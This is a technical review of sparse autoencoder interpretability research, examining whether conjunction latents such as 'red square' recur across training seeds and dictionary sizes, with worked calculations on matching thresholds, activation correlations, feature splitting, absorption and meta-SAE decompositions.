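If the directions for "red" and "square" have cosine $g$, the cosine between "red" and "red square" is $\sqrt{(1+g)/2}$, which falls below 0.7 once $g$ is less than −0.02. According to Jedryszek and Crook, two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.035. With a threshold of 0.7, an overlap no larger than expected by chance can therefore determine whether "red square" counts as a recurrence of "red".

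Cosines also rise when decoder directions share a common component. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations from a language model into clusters and found that the average cosine between the clusters' centres was 0.36. It dropped to almost zero after they subtracted the overall mean. Some SAEs start training from such centres. If every decoder direction had a shared component of that size, the cosine between "red square" and "red triangle" would rise from 0.50 to 0.68.

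One remedy is to report results at several thresholds. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 rejects all the pairs in the table, but it would still match "red" with "red square" if the square component were less than about half as large as the red one. It would also reject many recurring latents that the SAE learned imprecisely, which affects rare latents most. The threshold matters less for comparing SAE designs. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied it, the share of stable latents changed but the order of the designs did not.

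### Matching by activation

Instead of comparing weights, one can run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the activations of each pair of latents:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\text{Cov}(f_i, f'_j)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(f_i)\,\text{Var}(f'_j)}}$$

Suppose two latents each fire at a fixed strength, the first on a share $p$ of inputs and the second on a share $q$, all of which also activate the first. Their correlation is then

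$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

"Red" fires on 1/3 of inputs and "red square" on 1/9, so the correlation between their firing is 0.5. This is much further from a perfect match than a cosine of 0.707 suggests. Comparing activations also separates "red and square" from "red or square", because the correlation between their firing is only 0.32.

The advantage disappears when the parts usually occur together. If nine out of ten red things were squares, "red" and "red square" would correlate at 0.93. Activations are therefore least informative under the conditions in which conjunction latents are most likely to form. If red and square always occurred together, even the "red" and "square" latents would correlate perfectly, and only their directions would distinguish them.

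Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines direction and activation. The squared difference between what two latents add to the reconstruction, relative to the squared size of what the first adds, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine of their decoder directions, $\rho$ is here the cosine of their activations over all inputs, and $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. The result is near zero only if all three are near one. For "red" and "red square" in the example, $c = 0.707$, $\rho = 0.577$ and $r = 0.816$, and the error is exactly 1. This is as bad as matching "red" with a latent that never fires. It remains 1 however often red things are square, because whenever "red square" fires it adds an unwanted square component as large as the red one.

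Li tested matches directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from the model, separately removed the contribution of its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A match passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 512 pairs had decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7, and 208 of them failed.

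In the three main settings, no pair with a cosine below 0.7 passed, so a cosine above 0.7 seems necessary but far from sufficient. The best thresholds Li found for predicting the result from cosines alone were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. The combined formula made 23 to 34 wrong predictions per 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for the thresholds. Li added the formula after seeing the first results, but it still outperformed the thresholds on new images.

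*Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that methods for learning dictionaries rank in the same order whether latents are matched by decoder direction or by activation. The two ways of matching may still pair different latents. The activation comparison also averages over each whole image, so a latent for the red parts of an image and another for its square parts could look alike.

All of these methods compare single latents, so they can't show that "red square" in one dictionary corresponds to "red" and "square" together in another. Li also tried replacing latents with weighted sums of the other dictionary's latents, but this rarely turned a poor match into a good one. For conjunctions, we should expect this even when the model represents only the parts, because a sum of "red" and "square" is also active on red circles and blue squares. In the example, replacing "red square" with the best weighted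 sum gives an error of 0.67, well above Li's limit of 0.25. Failing to build a conjunction latent from part latents is therefore no evidence that the conjunction latent represents anything new.

### Chance, data order and starting weights

Some similarity between dictionaries arises by chance, and more when each latent has many candidates to match. In 512 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given latent has a cosine of about 0.18 with it. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, calculates such baselines and reports similarity as a multiple of them. For a small transformer with 128 dimensions, the mean maximum cosine levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. Reconstruction had stopped improving by epoch 20, while similarity kept rising for more than a thousand epochs. Restarting inactive latents during training briefly raised similarity to 0.89,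 but it fell again with further training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found decoder similarity within 1.5% of chance in SAEs whose reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement between activations lagged behind.

Random directions are too weak a baseline for a conjunction. A dictionary that contains "red" and "square" but no "red square" still reaches a cosine of 0.71 with a "red square" latent, which is far above chance. Showing that "red square" recurs therefore requires a cosine above 0.71.

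Other controls replace the model or the data. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, although many still received convincing explanations. Li trained SAEs on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, and at most one of 2,560 matches passed the removal test. When Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs, none of 4,608 passed. These controls show that the matches depend on more than the general shape of the data. Conjunction latents could still recur because their parts occur together, since random data with the right covariance don't reproduce which features occur together on a given input.

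What changed between runs also matters. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all varied the starting weights but kept the data in the same order. Their results show how much the starting weights matter, but completely independent runs might agree less.

Shared starting weights are a more serious problem. Brzozowski and Chung examined *archetypal SAEs*, which build each decoder direction from averages of real activations and had seemed unusually stable. In the published comparisons, every run had started from the same decoder directions, so the dictionaries agreed perfectly before training began. When Brzozowski and Chung started the runs from different random directions, the average distance between nearest latents (one minus their cosine) was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

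The same problem may affect Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose, citing DeepMind's interpretability team, report that every SAE in it was trained from the same random seed. They suspect that this explains why Balagansky and colleagues could match latents so well between neighbouring layers. A conjunction latent that appears in two Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size may have started from the same vector in both, so its recurrence is weaker evidence than recurrence between SAEs with different seeds.

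## How much of a dictionary comes back when only the seed changes, and why not the rest?

When two SAEs differ only in their random starting weights, the share of latents in one that have a match in the other ranges from under 2% to more than 90% in published experiments. This share depends on the model, the SAE's design and training, and the matching rule. The main seed studies report no separate figure for conjunction latents, so we have to infer how often they recur from results on whole dictionaries.

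### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens but shared only 42% of their latents under the strict rule, which compares encoder vectors as well as decoder directions. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

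With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given run still had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a partner in each new run, that figure would be about 1%, since $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. So latents must differ widely in how likely they are to recur.

All three figures already appeared in the version Paulo and Belrose released in January 2025. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, describes the matching more fully and calls latents without a partner "unpaired" instead of "orphan". It also leaves out a remark that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed.

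With their 96 SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues could estimate a recurrence rate for each latent. They trained each SAE on a billion tokens from the seventh layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. They then took one run as the reference and calculated

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs that contain a match for latent } i}{95}$$

This *reappearance probability* averaged about 0.75. Roughly half of the latents were stable (52% in one table and 45% in another), and slightly under a tenth were *unstable*, with a match in at most 5% of the other runs. Relatively few fell in the middle. The average is well above 42% partly because this rule compares only decoder directions, but the model and the width also differ.

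SAEs that use ReLU with an L1 penalty share more latents between seeds. At the same layer of GPT-2, up to 81% of their latents were stable. Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier studies of GPT-2 in which SAEs of this kind shared more than 90% of their latents between seeds, though those SAEs had fewer latents than the ones Paulo and Belrose trained.

More training reduces the unstable share but doesn't remove it. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at the end.

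Letting more latents fire at once makes runs agree less. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised *k* from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a steeper drop in SAEs with 8,192 latents trained on Pythia 70M. With three seeds, 64% of latents had a match in both other runs at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. Most latents never fired at *k* = 256, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

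Paulo and Belrose also found that seeds agree less at higher *k* and more after longer training. They take this as a sign that feature absorption is not the main reason seeds disagree, because absorption gets worse at low *k* and with longer training. The same reasoning should apply to conjunctions, since a low *k* increases the incentive to cover several features with one latent. If conjunction latents caused most of the disagreement, lowering *k* should have increased it.

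The effect of width is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. But when Gerasimov and colleagues widened the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of stable latents rose from 34% to 39% at one layer of GPT-2 and fell from 51% to 32% at one layer of Pythia 160M.

The amount of data matters more than reconstruction quality would suggest. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on samples of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2b, the share of latents that met the strict rule was:

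| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference's even at 5 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct well long before its latents have settled. These runs probably shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (number 2782 matches number 2782), which would be very unlikely if the weights differed. If the starting weights were shared, runs with different seeds might agree even less at these token budgets.

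Two studies of the same layer of Pythia 70M show how much the training recipe can affect recurrence. Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10% of latents in ordinary TopK SAEs had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, while *Neighbor Crowding* found that 64% had a match in both other runs. The dictionaries in the first study were twice as wide, but training length could also explain a gap of this size. In *Neighbor Crowding*, the share of stable latents among those that were clearly stable or unstable rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. A low recurrence rate for a conjunction latent may therefore mean only that the SAEs needed more training.

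### Which latents recur

Song and colleagues reported that rare latents are less consistent, which counts against conjunctions, but frequency only weakly predicts which latents recur. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had a partner in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but many unmatched latents fired more often than fully shared ones. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, picking the more frequent of two latents, one stable and one unstable, identifies the stable one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

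The crowding around a latent is a better guide to whether it recurs. The study measured crowding as the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. They had thought every run would be forced to find the isolated latents, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. Given one stable and one unstable latent, picking the more crowded one finds the stable one 82% of the time. A classifier using crowding, frequency and four other statistics reaches 87%.

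For coloured shapes, this suggests that conjunction latents should recur better than part latents, judging by crowding alone. "Red square" has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the four other conjunctions that share its colour or shape, so a complete family of conjunction latents is crowded, while part latents at right angles to each other have a cosine of zero. This is an extrapolation, because the study did not examine what the crowded latents stood for.

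Removing stable latents also does more damage than removing unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Removing the stable latents still damaged both reconstruction and next-word prediction far more, possibly in part because stable latents more often fire very strongly. This result is an average over many latents and texts, so an unstable conjunction latent could still matter on the few inputs where it fires.

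Gerasimov and colleagues then had a language model explain what activates each latent. Among explanations that predicted activation reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy.

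The stable examples included a latent for "no longer", but this doesn't establish that conjunctions recur. The latent needs two words to occur together, but the model may treat a fixed phrase as a single unit, in which case the latent combines nothing. The unstable examples also include apparent conjunctions, such as a latent for words containing "bron" or "bro" in medical contexts. Sorting latents by whether their explanation mentions a phrase doesn't separate conjunctions from parts.

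### Different directions in the same subspace

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, whose many local optima let training end in different places. In the ICLR version they add that TopK may make this worse because its output jumps when one latent displaces another. This explains why runs can differ, but not why half of the latents recur almost every time and a tenth almost never do.

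Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable latents lie in a *subspace* that all runs find but cover with different directions. Any two perpendicular arrows on a sheet of paper can describe every point on the sheet, and they still can if you rotate the pair. Similarly, two SAEs might cover the same part of the activation space but have no matching latents in it.

Their evidence comes from the decoder directions of the 96 SAEs. They calculated the *effective rank* of each group of latents, which measures how many dimensions its directions spread over. The unstable latents spread over about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, while equally large groups of stable latents spread over about 620. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs.

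However, a subspace of 450 dimensions out of 768 is not very low-dimensional. Even a random subspace of that size would capture, on average, 59% of the squared length of any set of directions, so part of the agreement is expected by chance. A second test gives stronger evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run, and it worked almost as well on the other runs. Unstable latents therefore occupy particular regions that different runs share.

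They also built synthetic data in which the proposed mechanism could operate. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features at equal strength. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

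Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the match rate of 0.25. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees on either side, which covers a quarter of all directions in a plane, so a single random latent in another run would give a rate of 0.25. If that run had placed twenty latents at random in the plane, almost every direction would have had a match. The SAEs must therefore have placed few latents in the plane, or latents that pointed partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the synthetic model shows one way instability can arise, and that unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

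The researchers partly recovered the features in the plane another way. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, added the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the original latents were, but the method required knowing how many features to look for. When the researchers put the recovered directions into the decoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve, so the SAE's loss did not favour the true features.

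A shared subspace could also produce false matches if a crowded region in one run contained a direction within 0.7 of almost anything in the same region of another. *Neighbor Crowding* tested this by comparing when the latents fired. Stable latents and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The second-best matches had correlations near zero. Most of the best matches are therefore unlikely to pair a conjunction with one of its parts, since "red" and "red square" correlate at only 0.5 when colours and shapes are independent. The test covered only stable latents, so unstable ones could still be interchangeable directions in a shared subspace.

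### When the concept is a curve

Some concepts may have no natural set of directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week around a loop and colours on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. They call these curved shapes *manifolds*. Moving the activation gradually along a manifold changed the model's output smoothly, so these shapes affect what the model does.

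An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call *capture* and *tiling*. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, and the latents vary in strength as the concept changes. In tiling, each region of the manifold has its own latents. Nothing determines where one region ends and the next begins, so two runs can tile the same manifold differently and reconstruct it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the differences between seeds that others had reported.

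In the paper's experiments on Llama, five SAE designs all fell between the two. They needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. When representing calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that tracked the last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade. These SAEs split a year into two parts instead of storing every combination of decade and digit.

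This makes it harder to say what the parts of a conjunction are. If red has its own direction, "red" is a clear part of "red square". But if red is a stretch of a continuous surface, different runs may draw the line between red and orange in different places, and "red square" will then vary between runs along with "red".

### Nine conjunctions in five dimensions

Coloured shapes show how the argument about subspaces applies to conjunctions. The calculations here are inferences from the example and do not come from any of the seed studies. Suppose again that the model adds a colour direction $c_i$ to a shape direction $s_j$, with three of each at right angles. The nine sums are not independent, because

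$$(c_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{square}}) + (c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{circle}}) = (c_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{circle}}) + (c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})$$

Both sides contain the same four parts. Four independent equations of this kind connect the nine sums, so the sums span only five dimensions. In general, *m* colours and *n* shapes give *mn* conjunctions that span *m* + *n* − 1 dimensions.

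If latents could have negative activations, an SAE could leave out "red square" and build it as "red circle" plus "blue square" minus "blue circle". Five conjunction latents would then be enough to reconstruct all nine, and 81 different sets of five would work. Ordinary SAEs can only add latents, not subtract them, so they can't reconstruct "red square" exactly this way. Their closest approximation adds equal amounts of the four conjunctions that share a color or shape with "red square", which leaves a squared error equal to one third of the squared length of "red square".

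A more realistic case is a dictionary that has all six part latents and room for three of the nine conjunctions. If every pairing is equally common, every conjunction latent lowers the loss by the same amount, and the starting weights determine which three a run learns. A conjunction learned in one run would recur in another only one time in three. At a threshold of 0.7 it would still seem to recur every time, because it would match the latent for one of its parts. If red squares were more common than the other pairings, every run would tend to learn "red square" first. The conjunctions that recurred would be the most common ones, even though the model only adds colour to shape.

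The picture changes when there is room for all nine. With fixed strengths and one latent active at a time, all runs that reconstruct the data perfectly agree on the nine conjunctions, as in the example that gave a PW-MCC of 1. The parts are less certain. For any vector $t$,

$$(c_i + t) + (s_j - t) = c_i + s_j$$

A TopK SAE with six latents, two of which fire at a time, could therefore add the same vector to all its colour directions, subtract it from all its shape directions, and reconstruct every input just as well. Inputs with a colour but no shape would rule this out, as would colour and shape strengths that vary independently. Without either, separate runs would find the same nine conjunctions but could find different directions for the six colours and shapes, even though the model represents only the colours and shapes as units.

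Finding the same subspace in every run doesn't help decide between parts and conjunctions either. The conjunctions span five dimensions, all within the six that the parts span, so a run that learned only parts would cover nearly the same subspace as a run that learned only conjunctions.

The number of dimensions could be more informative. If the model adds an interaction component $r_{ij}$ for each pairing, these components can add up to four dimensions, so the nine conjunctions can span nine. The equation between the two pairs of coloured shapes then no longer has to hold, and an SAE has fewer ways to swap one conjunction for others. So if nine conjunction latents recurred, we could check whether their decoder directions varied substantially outside a five-dimensional space. Small training errors would always produce some variation there, so it would have to be larger than the differences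 between runs. None of the seed studies reports such a measurement.

### When theory guarantees agreement

Long before SAEs, mathematicians studied when a sparse decomposition is unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a condition based on the *spark* of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, an input made from *m* latents can't also be made from a different set of *m* or fewer latents.

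The spark of the nine conjunctions is four, because the equation above shows that four of them are linearly dependent, and no three are. The guarantee therefore covers inputs with one coloured shape but not inputs with two. If a red square and a blue circle appear together, two runs with the same dictionary can respond differently, one activating "red square" and "blue circle" and the other "red circle" and "blue square". Both reconstruct the input perfectly.

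Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even when the dictionary is fixed, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and activate different latents. They also give conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the activations: reconstruction error is low, latents that fire on any one or two inputs point in sufficiently different directions, activation strengths vary, and no two latents always fire together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be recovered under related assumptions, including that features seldom occur together.

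These guarantees are weakest where conjunction latents are most likely to form, because the proofs assume that features vary in which ones occur together or in how strongly they occur. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a sample will approach the same dictionary as one trained on all the data, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. Their theorem doesn't help in these cases because it is uncertain whether the solution is unique.

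### Attempts to make seeds agree

Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE to meet their conditions more closely. They allowed negative activations, penalised overlap between latents likely to fire together, and gave the encoder several steps instead of one. With all three changes, separate runs on synthetic data activated almost exactly the same latents, with an overlap of 0.997 out of 1 on the simpler of two datasets. On Pythia 160M the overlap was 0.375, slightly below the 0.398 of an ordinary TopK SAE. Allowing negative activations without the other two changes gave the highest overlap on Pythia, 0.631. The full version had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so they suspect that the remaining disagreement comes from training and not from a limit on what the encoder can compute.

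Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, and the share of live latents that met the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at *k* = 40 the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of latents that met it rose much less than the share did, from at most 330 to about 600 (35% of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size.

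Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from latents pooled across many runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents most likely to recur, and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Even this short training made some latents less likely to recur, which suggests that directions that rarely recur can still help reconstruction. If some of these directions are conjunction latents, choosing latents for stability could remove them even when the model uses the conjunction.

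*Beyond SAEs* replaces the encoder with a search, run for each input, for the activations that best balance reconstruction and sparsity, then updates the dictionary. Averaged over two vision models and two language models, matched decoder directions had a cosine of 0.84 and matched activations a correlation of 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six SAE designs. On synthetic data, agreement between seeds closely followed recovery of the true features (r = 0.90 for dictionaries), but the paper notes that agreement does not establish recovery. The synthetic features also occurred independently, so there was little reason for conjunctions to form.

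One of its examples from CLIP, a vision model, has the geometry we would expect from conjunctions. An ordinary SAE had a single latent for beer bottles and related objects. The new method had five, which responded to details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. Each of the five had a cosine above 0.7 to the single latent and about 0.5 to the others, much as "red square" and "red triangle" have a cosine of 0.71 to "red" and 0.5 to each other. So the five latents could each combine a general beer feature with a more specific one that the model represents separately. They could equally be five distinct visual features with something in common, which is closer to how *Beyond SAEs* describes them, and either kind could recur across seeds.

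## What happens to latents and conjunctions as the dictionary grows?

In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 latents, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, which the researchers discovered only after decoding the strings. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more latents for base64. Bricken and colleagues called this *feature splitting*.

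They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries only summarise. If so, the narrower latents in larger dictionaries are closer to what the model represents. But they also saw latents merge. Small dictionaries tended to have latents for a token or for a kind of text, while larger ones had latents for a token in a kind of text. One dictionary had over a hundred of these for "the". A latent for "the" in machine-learning papers could be a true feature that the small dictionary had no room for, or a combination of "the" and "machine-learning paper".

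Bricken and colleagues note that this latent raises the probability of words such as "dataset", whereas the broader latent for "the" in mathematical prose does so for words such as "denominator". This fits either reading, because the effects of different directions on the next word roughly add up in a one-layer model. A direction that was just the sum of "the" and "machine-learning paper" would therefore also make machine-learning nouns more likely.

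### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a small dictionary has latents for "red" and "square", and the model's features are equally strong and at right angles. A larger dictionary could differ from it in four ways:

- **Splitting:** "crimson" and "scarlet" latents replace "red".
- **Absorption:** a "ruby" latent appears whose decoder direction includes red, and "red" stops firing on rubies.
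- **Composition:** a "red square" latent fires on red squares in place of "red" and "square".
- **A new feature:** a "striped" latent appears and fires alongside the others.

| Change | Cosine of the new latent with "red" | Active latents on the affected inputs | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | near 1 | 1, as before | about the same |
| Absorption | 0.71 | 1, as before | lower |
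| Composition | 0.71 | 1 instead of 2 | the same |
| New feature | 0 | one more | lower |

The cosine doesn't distinguish absorption from composition, because "ruby" and "red square" both contain red and one other thing. They differ in whether the smaller dictionary had a latent for that other thing. Likewise, "letters in base64" is a split if the smaller dictionary had no latent for letters, and a composition if it did.

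*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) models splitting as several narrower latents that keep the old latent's decoder direction and divide its inputs among them. If two latents share the activity equally, each has a decoder cosine of 1 with the old latent but an activation cosine of only 0.71. Such a split would not lower the error or the sparsity penalty, so the training loss does not favor it. Real splits presumably lower the loss because the narrower latents have different decoder directions. In base64, for instance, a digit token predicts that the next token is not a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged adjacent digits into one token.

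### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from individual latents, so they could add latents from one SAE to another, or swap them, and measure how the error changed. They call this *stitching*.

Leask and colleagues first added each latent from the dictionary of 1,536, one at a time, to the dictionary of 768. This usually lowered the error if the latent had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, and usually raised it otherwise, because the SAE then added much the same thing twice. The effect switched at a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so they call a latent *novel* if its highest similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7, and a *reconstruction latent* otherwise.

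Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 were novel, and adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, error rose by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and 0.29 in the larger one, so the smaller SAE was missing something that the larger one captured. Between SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a match, so retraining alone can't explain why 43% were novel here.

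Leask and colleagues turned each dictionary into the next by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest in groups. Each group contained all the latents linked by cosine similarities above 0.7. Four of these steps took them from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0, and swapping groups lowered it, as we would expect if some of the swapped latents were compositions. The paper is less clear about how swapping affected the error. Its main text reports a decrease on average, but a caption in the appendix describes an increase in most cases.

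The number of latents active per input (L0) rose from 35 at the smallest dictionary size to about 44 at 6,144 latents, then stayed between 42 and 44. Squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 across the eight SAEs. If larger dictionaries had mainly combined existing latents, L0 should have fallen. More likely, the new latents raised L0 about as much as the combined ones lowered it.

The most direct sign of composition was that some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe these as interpolations or compositions, and geometry can help distinguish the two. If the smaller dictionary's latents are at right angles, the squares of a new latent's cosines with them can't add up to more than 1. The new latent can therefore have a cosine of 0.7 with two of them, because the squares add up to 0.98, but not with three. If a latent is that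 close to three, some of those three must already resemble each other, as latents for "red", "pink" and "orange" might. That looks more like dividing up related concepts differently than combining independent features.

The cosine threshold also makes the label "novel" misleading for conjunctions. A pure "red square" latent is just close enough to "red" to count as a reconstruction latent, but an interaction component slightly more than a fifth as long as either part would make it novel. "Large red square" also counts as novel, even if the smaller dictionary has latents for all three of its parts. Adding that latent to the smaller dictionary would count the parts twice, so measuring the reconstruction error would reveal the mistake. Leask and colleagues used cosines as a shortcut because there are too many combinations of latents to test. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they found a threshold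 of 0.4 worked better.

### What a meta-SAE can and can't show

Leask and colleagues also looked for compositions within a single dictionary. They trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them per direction.

The decompositions are often easy to interpret. The "Einstein" latent contained meta-latents for astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, as well as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A latent for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

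To test these readings, the researchers had a language model write an explanation of each meta-latent. They then gave it the explanations of the meta-latents active on one SAE latent and asked it to pick that latent's explanation from five options. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options came from random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough. For example, "sports" alone would usually identify a latent for rugby. The test shows that the decompositions carry information about the latents, but not that they are complete.

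The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction was only slightly worse. This is better evidence for composition than the readable labels, because the replacement directions come from an SAE that was trained without the larger dictionary.

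Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger SAEs are often compositions rather than atomic. We would expect this of a pure conjunction, since its direction is a weighted sum of its parts. But a genuine "red square" latent would also decompose into "red" and "square", with an interaction component left over. A successful decomposition is therefore weak evidence of which kind of conjunction a latent is, and the part that the meta-SAE fails to explain is more informative.

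That part is large. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions and left 45% unexplained. The 55% is not a product of chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. If the other 45% were all interaction, the interaction component would typically be 0.9 times as long as all the explained parts together. That seems too large to be the whole story, and there are at least three other explanations:

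- Some parts may have no meta-latent, because 2,304 is a small dictionary.
- A limit of about four meta-latents on average may leave out some of the parts of a complex latent such as "Einstein".
- Decoder directions contain noise from training. If two runs learn the same direction plus unrelated noise of equal size, their cosine equals the shared fraction of the squared length. A latent that recurs with a cosine of 0.8 would then be one fifth noise.

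Repeating the decomposition on several seeds would distinguish an interaction component from noise, because the component, unlike noise, should recur. A part missing from the meta-SAE would also recur, so the meta-SAE would need enough latents to include all the parts.

The "Einstein" example suggests that the remainder is not all error. The chemist Manfred Eigen was also a famous German scientist whose name starts with E, so the sum of those properties is the same for both men. A model that has learned different facts about them needs something beyond that sum, which could be either an interaction component or a separate feature for the name.

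A later paper, *MetaSAEs* (2026), trains the SAE and the meta-SAE together and penalises the SAE for directions that the meta-SAE can decompose. In GPT-2 large, this reduced co-occurrence between latents by 7.5%, after adjusting for how often each latent fires, and raised the squared error by 9.3%. *MetaSAEs* treats lower co-occurrence as a sign that latents are more atomic. For coloured shapes, though, it could mean that latents are less atomic, since replacing the "red" and "square" latents with conjunction latents would also lower co-occurrence.

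### How a specific latent takes over from a general one

The idea of absorption comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). Its toy experiment used an SAE with four latents and four features whose directions were at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. In a second version of the data, feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 then fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

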